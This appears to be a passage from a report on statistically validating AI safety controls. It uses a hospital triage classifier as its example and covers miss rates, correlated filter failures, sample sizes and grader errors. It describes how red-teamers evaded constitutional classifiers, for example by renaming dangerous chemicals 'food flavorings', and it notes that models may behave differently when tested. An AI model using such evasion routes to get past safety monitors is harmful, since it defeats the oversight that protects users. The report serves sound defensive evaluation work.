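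It assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that someone who saw them all shuffled together couldn't tell which were which. A new group of patients, a change in the way people describe symptoms, or someone trying to avoid detection would break that assumption. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the labelled cases must be independent of the data that trained the classifier. The hospital therefore can't reuse its training messages here, since the classifier probably scores those unusually well.

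The guarantee also holds only on average over the possible sets of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines gut polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. They chose the setting with 1,000 images, checked it on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. If the hospital chose its setting with its 999 emergencies, the true miss rate would be above 1% about 46% of the time. Conformal risk control is a reasonable way to choose the setting, but it can't replace an acceptance test on fresh cases. The hospital would be wise to aim below 1% when choosing.

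The loss must also never increase when the setting becomes more cautious. The classifier's own misses always meet this condition, but a count that includes alerts the nurse overlooks may not, because nurses overlook more alerts when they get too many. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount when the condition doesn't hold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such cases and to several settings at once, which would suit a control with two classifiers. The strength of this extended guarantee depends on how much the risk would change if one case were added to or removed from the labelled set.

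Researchers have begun to apply related methods to language models. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) computes an upper bound on the risk of a model's outputs that holds with a chosen probability, instead of on average. But it defines risk as one minus the "safe" score that a guardrail model (a classifier that checks outputs) gives the output. If the guardrail gives a dangerous answer a high score, that answer counts as low-risk, and the bound doesn't cover the mistake. The hospital's labels therefore have to come from nurses, not from a guardrail model.

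### What real controls achieve

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of its filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check the model's answer as it appears. They generated much of the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

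The first prototype held up well against attack, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and no report obtained all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. The control as a whole therefore acted too late, even though the classifier had worked.

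Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with far fewer false alarms. On held-out automated attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They chose the operating points by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. The hospital instead starts from a limit on misses. Anthropic's approach makes sense for a product with a very large number of harmless users, but it sets no limit on the miss rate based on tolerable risk.

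A year later, the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Attackers got past the older design by, for instance, having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which seems harmless when the answer is checked without the question. To reduce computation, the final system first runs a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

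| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. Much of the reported fall in refusals, however, probably comes from the operating point or the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The security figures rest on too few events to show that the final system is more robust. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against it, and they would have found about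 two at the exchange classifier's rate.

These vulnerability rates count discoveries per attempt by people who were looking for gaps, so they measure how hard a gap is to find and are not miss rates either. The refusal rate is closer to what the hospital needs. Cunningham and colleagues measured it during a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. The hospital could do the same before launch to measure false alarms at no risk to patients. However, it could not copy the 0.05% rate, because that would allow only 500 alerts a year for 2,000 emergencies.

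OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its misuse monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the monitor missed 5.2% and 19.4%. An average would have hidden this nearly fourfold difference. OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, using borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, so the miss rate on typical harmful requests could well be lower. The results table doesn't include false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell whether the 94.8% recall reflects a good classifier or a very cautious threshold for flagging requests.

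A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures both misses and false alarms. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so misses roughly halved. False alarms, or refusals of harmless requests, rose from 1% to 4.7%. These results alone don't show whether the newer system is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or simply more cautious. To find out, a tester would have to set both systems to the same false-alarm rate and compare their misses, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

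### Why two filters are weaker than they look

Suppose the hospital can't find a classifier that misses fewer than 5% of emergencies without raising too many false alarms. It might run two classifiers and alert a nurse if either flags the message. If each missed 5% of emergencies independently of the other, both would miss 0.25% of emergencies (0.05 × 0.05), well below the 1% threshold.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this kind of reasoning in 1986. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote, which relied on the versions failing independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about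 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Although the students had worked separately, they tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. A second version can still be useful, but engineers can't simply multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) sets out what an organisation can conclude under different assumptions. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the filters' miss rates, and suppose the system fails only if every filter misses.

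- With no assumption about how the failures relate, the joint miss rate is at most the smallest ε.
- If the failures are independent, it is at most ε₁ × ε₂ × …
- If a common cause is present on a share γ of demands, and the failures are independent otherwise, it is at most γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

For the hospital, the common cause might be serving software that cuts off long messages before they reach either filter. If 1% of emergencies come at the end of such a message, and each filter misses 5% of the rest, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, so the pair fails the 1% threshold. A third filter of the same quality would lower the bound only to about 1.01%, because it would receive the same shortened message. Eslamimehr concludes that, in general, when γ is larger than the target, improving the individual filters cannot show that the system meets the target. With two filters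 at 5%, the hospital has to bring γ below about 0.75%, and repairing the serving software is probably the cheapest way to do that.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every filter fails whenever the common cause is present. Its main practical weakness is that someone has to estimate γ. Eslamimehr wants the evidence required for a release to include that estimate and the measured correlations between filters.

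### The beta factor

IEC 61508 addresses the same problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's dangerous failures that would also disable its duplicate. Suppose a boiler has two pressure sensors, and each has a 1% chance of having failed when the shutdown needs it. If their failures were independent, the chance that both had failed would be 0.01%. With a beta of 10%, common causes such as a blocked pipe or a wrong calibration add 0.1%, which brings the chance to about 0.11%. The second sensor therefore makes a complete loss of sensing about nine times less likely, instead of a hundred times. Engineers estimate beta from a checklist that gives credit for precautions such as physical separation, different technologies and separate maintenance. The estimate for sensors is usually between 1% and 10%.

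If two filters each miss 5%, a beta of 10% gives a joint miss rate of about 0.7%, which passes, while a beta of 20% gives about 1.16%, which fails. The hospital can't look up which beta is closer to the truth, because the checklist covers hardware and has no entry for two classifiers trained on the same messages. The beta factor is still useful because the hospital can ask a supplier what share of one filter's misses the other would also miss.

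### Measuring how far AI filters fail together

If testers run both filters on the same cases, they can answer that question directly. Eslamimehr gives the exact relation for two filters, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

joint miss rate = ε₁ε₂ + ρ × √(ε₁(1 − ε₁) × ε₂(1 − ε₂))

If two filters each fail 5% of the time, they both fail at a rate of 0.25% + 4.75% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.16 raises this rate to the hospital's 1% limit.

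OpenAI's monitor figures suggest that real correlations may be much higher. OpenAI reports recall separately for checks on prompts and checks on the model's answers. This inference assumes, though OpenAI does not state, that these figures come from the same cases and that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it.

| Area | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both miss, if independent | Overall misses reported | Implied correlation |
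|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% | about 0.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% | about 0.8 |

The second check halves the misses in biology but hardly helps in cybersecurity, where the two checks together miss 19.4% and the better one alone would miss 20.2%. The test set is made of difficult cases, which probably exaggerates the correlation between the two checks' misses.

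Using different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to share errors, but so did the more accurate models from different developers. The 60% figure can't be used directly in the formula above, because two filters that both miss an emergency always give the same wrong answer. It is still a reason to expect that two leading models judging the same messages will miss many of the same emergencies.

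Giving the second control a different kind of input seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that uses the guarded model's activations. Its scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with the text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. They chose the best weighting for each pair on the test set, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well. For the hospital, a second classifier trained on the same messages would probably help less than a short form that asks every patient about chest pain, breathing and bleeding.

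### Alert rules and their false alarms

A second filter also adds false alarms, and the number depends on the rule for combining the filters. The table assumes that each filter has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that all errors are independent.

| When the control alerts a nurse | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter flags the message (no second filter) | 5% | 1% |
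| Either of two filters flags it | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Both of two filters flag it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three filters flag it | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Alerting when either filter flags a message would send nurses nearly 20,000 ordinary messages a year, twice the hospital's limit. Industrial plants often use two-out-of-three voting because it reduces both dangerous failures and spurious trips. But voting is just as vulnerable to failures with a common cause. If a common cause makes all three filters miss 1% of emergencies, the miss rate under voting rises from 0.73% to about 1.7%.

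A cascade like Anthropic's follows the "both" rule, because its second filter checks only what a low-compute first filter flags. The cascade therefore misses at least as much as the first filter does, so it works only if that filter flags traffic liberally. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%.

The safest way to get the joint miss rate is to test the whole arrangement on the same emergencies and count those that reach no nurse. This count includes any dependence between the filters that those emergencies bring out, so the hospital doesn't need to estimate γ, β or ρ. If that isn't possible, the hospital can test the second filter on the emergencies that the first one missed. When the first filter misses 5% of emergencies, the second may miss at most 20% of those. Sharma and colleagues report that,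 in a sample of earlier attack prompts, 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers, 2% with the input classifier, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier therefore let through a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input classifier, which would be slightly above the hospital's 20% limit.

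## How many test cases a pass requires

The miss rate measured in a test can be higher or lower than the true rate by chance. The true rate is the one the control would show over an unlimited number of similar emergencies. Suppose the hospital tests 300 emergencies and passes any control that misses three or fewer, because three in 300 is 1%. A control with a true miss rate of 2% would miss six on average, but about 15% of the time it would miss three or fewer and pass.

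The pass rule should therefore compare the 1% limit with a confidence bound rather than the measured rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest true miss rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time. For three misses in 300, it is about 2.6%, so the control fails. This assumes that the test emergencies resemble the ones patients will send, which a bigger test doesn't ensure.

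### Plans for a 1% limit

The simplest plan allows no misses. If a control misses a share p of emergencies, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a control at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With p at 1% this gives 298.07, so the hospital needs 299 emergencies with no misses. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Similarly, n cases with no misses put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 3 ÷ n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answered none of them harmfully could still have a true rate of harmful answers as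 high as about 0.57% on prompts of that kind.

A plan can also allow a few misses if it uses more cases. The hospital sums the binomial probabilities of every number of misses from zero up to the permitted number, and finds the smallest n at which a control that misses 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. This requires 473 cases if one miss is allowed, 628 for two and 773 for three. Three misses in 773 is a measured rate of 0.39%, which is well under the 1% limit to allow for luck.

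Ordinary messages are plentiful, so the false-alarm limit is easy to test. Finding enough emergencies takes much more work because they make up only 0.2% of traffic. Nurses would have to read about 150,000 random messages to find 299 emergencies.

### The cost to good controls

Under all of these plans, a control that is only moderately better than the limit will often fail. The table gives the chance of passing at four true miss rates.

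| Emergencies tested | Misses allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% | 5% |
| about 1,940 | 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% | 5% |

Each row gives a few points on what quality engineers call an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true rate. A perfect test would pass everything below 1% and fail everything above it. In a real test, the chance of passing falls gradually as the true rate rises, and using more cases makes the curve steeper.

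Two risks describe the curve. The first is the chance of passing a bad control, which the hospital has fixed at 5%. The second is the chance of failing a good one, which is 78% under the 299-case plan for a control that misses 0.5%. A team whose good controls keep failing will start to treat failures as bad luck and press for exceptions. The second risk is easy to neglect because it seems to affect only the engineers.

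The hospital should estimate the control's failure rate before it picks a plan. If its engineers think they can reach 0.1%, 299 or 473 cases are enough. If they expect 0.5% at best, they need close to 2,000 cases, about as many emergencies as the hospital receives in a year.

The chance that a control that passed is over the limit can also be much higher than 5%, because it depends on how many of the candidates were over the limit to begin with. Suppose nine candidates in ten miss just over 1% of cases and one in ten misses 0.5%. Under the 299-case plan, the candidates over the limit pass about 5% of the time and the others about 22%. Because nine times as many candidates are over the limit, they make up about two-thirds of those that pass. A pass therefore deserves less trust when it comes from a team with a poor record.

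### Small test sets and error bars

Many AI test suites are much smaller than any of these plans. A control that passes 19 of 20 cases has a measured pass rate of 95%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about 78%, so the control could fail more than one time in five.

The usual formula for error bars can understate the uncertainty in small samples. It assumes the measured average follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. For 19 out of 20, it gives a range from about 85% to 105%. For 20 out of 20, it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

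Bowyer and colleagues were partly criticizing Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends the normal formula for language model tests in general. They accept the formula for tests with thousands of examples. Even that is optimistic for a safety control, because the formula's accuracy depends more on the number of misses than on the number of cases. With three misses in 1,000 cases, the normal formula gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.58% on the miss rate, while an exact calculation gives about 0.77%.

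Bowyer and colleagues suggest the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one as replacements, and they consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval needlessly wide. The plans above use the exact method. The choice hardly matters for a run with no misses, because the exact method requires 299 cases and a Bayesian method that starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely requires 298.

Statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* summarised in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because it also depends on which questions were chosen for the benchmark. The hospital needs the second kind because the 299 messages in its test set matter only as a sample of similar messages. NIST also recommends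 mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and how consistently a system answers it. These models can narrow the intervals, but they require more assumptions.

Official guidance doesn't yet go much further for safety controls. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to work out in advance how large a difference a test can detect (power analysis), but it excludes safeguard testing.

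### Comparing a new version with the old one

Comparisons need more cases than a fixed limit does, because both measurements are uncertain. For two separate sets of cases, the number needed in each is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a one-sided test a 5% risk of a false alert, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the hospital needs about 3,700 emergencies per version, nearly two years' worth.

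Running both versions on the same emergencies reduces the number of cases needed. Only cases that one version catches and the other misses help show which is better. If the new version misses everything the old one missed plus some more, roughly 1,300 cases are enough. If it repeats only half of the old version's misses, about 2,500 are needed. McNemar's test is the standard way to compare such paired results. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. With nine emergencies missed only by the new version and two missed only by the old, a split at least that unfavorable to the new version would then occur about 3% of the time. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", since models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

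A test can miss a real rise. With 300 emergencies per version, a rise from 0.5% to 2% would go undetected at least half the time. A rule that approves an update unless the test finds significant harm therefore makes a harmful update more likely to pass when the test is small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports a simulation in which this kind of rule approved an update in 99.7% of trials, although the update was slightly beyond its tolerance on one of 32 groups of cases.

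The alternative is a non-inferiority test, which passed the same update 2.6% of the time. The organisation first sets a margin, the largest worsening it would accept. The update passes only if the upper confidence bound on the worsening is below that margin, so an update without enough evidence fails. Drug trials work this way. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment in children, with a margin of eight percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points and the upper end of the confidence interval was 3.9, so the trial succeeded.

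Margins don't carry over from one field to another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two percentage points to compare the accuracy of decision models and advises a smaller one where a wrong action has serious consequences. For the hospital, adding two points to a 0.5% miss rate would permit 50 missed emergencies a year.

However, a strict margin may be impossible to test. If both versions really miss 0.5% of emergencies, the hospital needs about 2,500 emergencies per version to show that the new one is less than 0.5 points worse. With a margin of 0.2 points, it needs over 15,000, which is more than seven years of emergencies. Pairing might halve that, but the test would still take years. For a control this good, the hospital has to decide mostly by the fixed 1% limit.

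### Cases that are not independent

Test writers often start from a few scenarios and reword each one many times. If the hospital writes ten wordings for each of 30 scenarios, it has 300 messages, but a control that handles one wording correctly will probably handle most of the others too. If the ten wordings of each scenario always pass or fail together, the test has only 30 independent cases, and a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

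The 300 messages are usually equivalent to somewhere between 30 and 300 independent cases. To estimate the number, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With ten wordings per group and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 messages are equivalent to about 55 independent cases. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, making the result about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. Miller's correction relies on large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it fails when there are few groups.

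Similarly, running 100 emergency messages three times each still gives only 100 test cases. Because a language model's replies vary, the repeats improve the estimate for those 100 messages, but they add no information about others. If the hospital can easily repeat runs, it can average the results for each message and treat the average as one observation.

A pass shouldn't be decided by majority vote. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single refusal tests of a small Llama model with the majority verdict over 20 runs and found that they agreed 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three runs per prompt, which makes sense for deciding how a model usually treats a prompt. But a patient gets only one run, and a control that misses a certain message one time in five would nearly always pass a 20-run majority vote on that message.

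Minimising the model's randomness during the test doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variation between questions. The hospital would also be testing a configuration it doesn't use.

### Several limits, several attempts and early stopping

The hospital has an overall limit and separate limits for language groups and types of emergency. Researchers who test many hypotheses normally make each test stricter, because at least one is likely to succeed by luck. That correction is unnecessary when a control must meet every limit, because a control that breaks one limit can be accepted only if it passes the test for that limit by luck. The chance of that is still at most 5%, as Zhang and colleagues show.

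Requiring a control to meet every limit can make a good control fail. If a control has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten limits, and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of meeting them all. Small groups make this worse because they provide few test cases. Only about 100 of the hospital's yearly emergencies arrive in languages other than English, and catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. Showing that the control meets a stricter limit for that group would take more than a year's cases.

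The correction is needed when a team chooses among candidates. A control that misses exactly 1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the team can retry with fresh cases after each failure, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 40%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a search through 100 harmful candidates released one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% risk among the candidates reduced this to 3%. If the hospital wants to allow two attempts, it can give each a 2.5% risk, which raises the number of cases the control must handle without a miss from 299 to 368 per attempt.

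Reusing the same cases is worse than retrying with new ones, because engineers who see which emergencies the control missed will fix those, and the next test then measures how well they fixed them. A repaired control needs to go through the whole test plan again with new cases. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system.

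Checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good is also a form of retrying. Sequential tests make it legitimate to stop early based on the results so far. Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, compares two possibilities, here a bad control that misses 1% of emergencies and a good one that misses 0.5%. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each emergency the control catches multiplies the score by 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005, and each miss multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.01, or one half. The control passes when the score reaches 20.

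*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such scores, now called e-values, as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Someone who starts with £1 in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding £20. A control that misses 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the hospital checks the score.

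With this freedom, a control with no misses needs 595 cases to pass instead of 299, and each miss adds about 140. Wald's full test also has a lower boundary at which the control fails. If the boundaries allow a 20% risk of failing a good control, a control that misses 0.5% of cases would need roughly a third fewer cases on average than the fixed plan of 1,940. That may save months if nurses are labelling emergencies one by one.

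### Errors in the grading

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows which messages are emergencies and which ones the control missed. The control's log records whether it alerted a nurse, but clinicians must judge whether the message was an emergency, and they can be wrong. If 1% of the "emergencies" in the test set are really harmless, a perfect control that raises no alert for them will appear to miss 1% of emergencies and will pass the 299-case plan only 5% of the time.

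It is safer to have two nurses label every message separately and settle their disagreements before anyone runs the test. Reviewing the misses afterward and removing those that weren't emergencies corrects only the labeling errors that lower the control's score, and the reviewers know what result they want.

Tests of refusals or written answers also need someone to judge the outcome, and developers often give this job to another language model. Say an AI grader recognises 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 97% of good answers (its specificity). If 1% of 1,000 answers are failures, it marks nine of the ten, plus about 30 good answers, and reports a failure rate of 3.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

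true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This recovers the 1%, but only if both of the grader's properties are known precisely. If its specificity were actually 96%, the formula would give a negative rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak grader.

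The opposite error, missing real failures, is more dangerous because it looks like success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-service agents that recognised only about 20% of the kinds of failure that people found. On one batch, its reported failure rate was zero. That result alone can't set any limit on the true rate, since a grader that never flags anything would give the same result. If the hospital knew that its grader caught exactly one failure in five, it would need about 1,500 cases with no flagged failures instead of 299.

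When failures are rare, a person should therefore check every answer the grader flags, which takes little work and removes the false positives. Failures the grader missed are harder to find, because nurses could read hundreds of answers it passed without seeing one. It is probably better to plant known failures among the test answers and count how many the grader flags.

### Very low failure rates

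Testing can feasibly show that a control meets the hospital's 1% threshold. The strict end of the range for a catastrophic misuse risk is one failure in 100,000 demands, and showing that a control meets it takes about 300,000 independent test cases with no failures.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for aircraft. If flight software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years. Testing is faster for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether each answer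 is right usually takes longer than producing it, and this is certainly true for the hospital.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for some period without failure should give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. After 299 emergencies without a miss, the hospital should expect about a 50% chance of at least one miss in the next 299, which take roughly eight weeks. Much more confidence than this has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

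Conservative Bayesian methods make that outside confidence explicit and require as little of it as possible. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 60% sure that this control misses no more than 0.5%", and the method assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits it. In this example, those beliefs assign 60% probability to a miss rate of exactly 0.5% and 40% to a rate just over 1%. The probability of 299 test cases with no misses is 22% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so after such a run the assessor can be at least 87% sure that the control meets the 1% limit. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to start at about 81%. For a neural network, it is hard to say what would justify the starting figure.

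People often cite the 1993 work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that cheap computing has made very long tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judgement of right and wrong answers can be trusted. This seems even more true of language models, which can produce a million test messages overnight without anyone knowing how many are realistic or correctly labelled.

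Some recent work tries to get more evidence from each test case. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 14 of every million prompts, even 100,000 prompts without harm would not double the odds that the system has half that rate. A test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones could shift the odds more. If a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm, at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Those percentages are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable way to find them for a real team.

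A large enough sample can still bound the rate of rare failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 700,000 samples to look for new types of failure. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of samples should appear about 20 times, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such types, the chance of missing at least one is up to 5%. The calculation assumes that the search recognises every type that appears ten times or more, so the grader problem applies here too.

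*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates the probability, however small, that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then fits a curve to the highest probabilities and extrapolates how high they will go when the model receives far more queries. The forecast depends on the shape of that curve and on future queries resembling the test ones, and the paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work. The hospital could use a simpler version of this method by looking at the scores from a run with no misses. If ten of the 299 emergencies scored only just above the operating point, the next batch could easily contain a miss.

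## When test results do not predict behaviour in use

Catching all 299 test emergencies is evidence of a miss rate below 1% only if they are a fair sample of the emergencies patients will send. The sample may be unfair because the hospital never decided which messages the control has to handle, or because those messages have since changed. Test results may also fail to predict behaviour in use if people learn to get round the control, if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if engineers have fitted the control to the test cases.

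### Defining and sampling the operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which a control has to work. "Detects emergencies in patient messages" is too vague to define one, because nobody could use it to decide which messages belong in the test. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose a stricter definition in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. Because nobody can write down the probability of every possible input, they have the developer describe in words how to collect one random case at a time, clearly enough that outsiders who know the field would all understand the description the same way.

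The hospital might number every text message that registered patients sent through its app or website in the past 12 months, draw numbers at random, and have two nurses label each message. To write this procedure down, someone has to decide, for example, whether a parent may write about a child and whether the control must handle photographs.

Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions than occur in use if they adjust the result to match the real proportions. Suppose the hospital tests 200 emergencies in English and 200 in other languages, and the control misses 1 of the English cases and 20 of the others. The raw miss rate is 5.25%. But 95% of real emergencies arrive in English, so the miss rate in use is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.98%.

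A change in domain can raise the miss rate even if the control stays the same. By the same calculation, if a new clinic raises the share of emergencies in other languages from 5% to 15%, the miss rate rises to about 1.9%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tested how well real ChatGPT conversations predict a new model's behaviour after release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7 of 13.

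The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. That is accurate enough to detect a marked deterioration but too imprecise for a pass mark, since a forecast of 0.6% is weak evidence that a model will meet a 1% limit if the true rate could be double. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst error concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

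They trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The hospital should therefore send its test messages through the same routing and serving software that patients use.

A sample of past messages cannot include future ones. The hospital can limit the damage by approving the system only for the kinds of messages it sampled and sending anything recognisably different, such as a message in a new language, straight to a nurse. It also needs checks during use to catch changes that its rules do not cover.

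### Controls that people try to defeat

Some controls, unlike the emergency classifier, face people who want to get past them. Suppose a second control stops the assistant from disclosing one patient's record to another. Testers try 1,000 known attacks and the control blocks 995. A real attacker can keep trying. With a 0.5% chance of success on each of 200 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each refusal, and others can copy a method that works. Nessler and colleagues likewise argue that testing a chatbot on randomly sampled prompts does not predict what happens when a user searches for a particular output.

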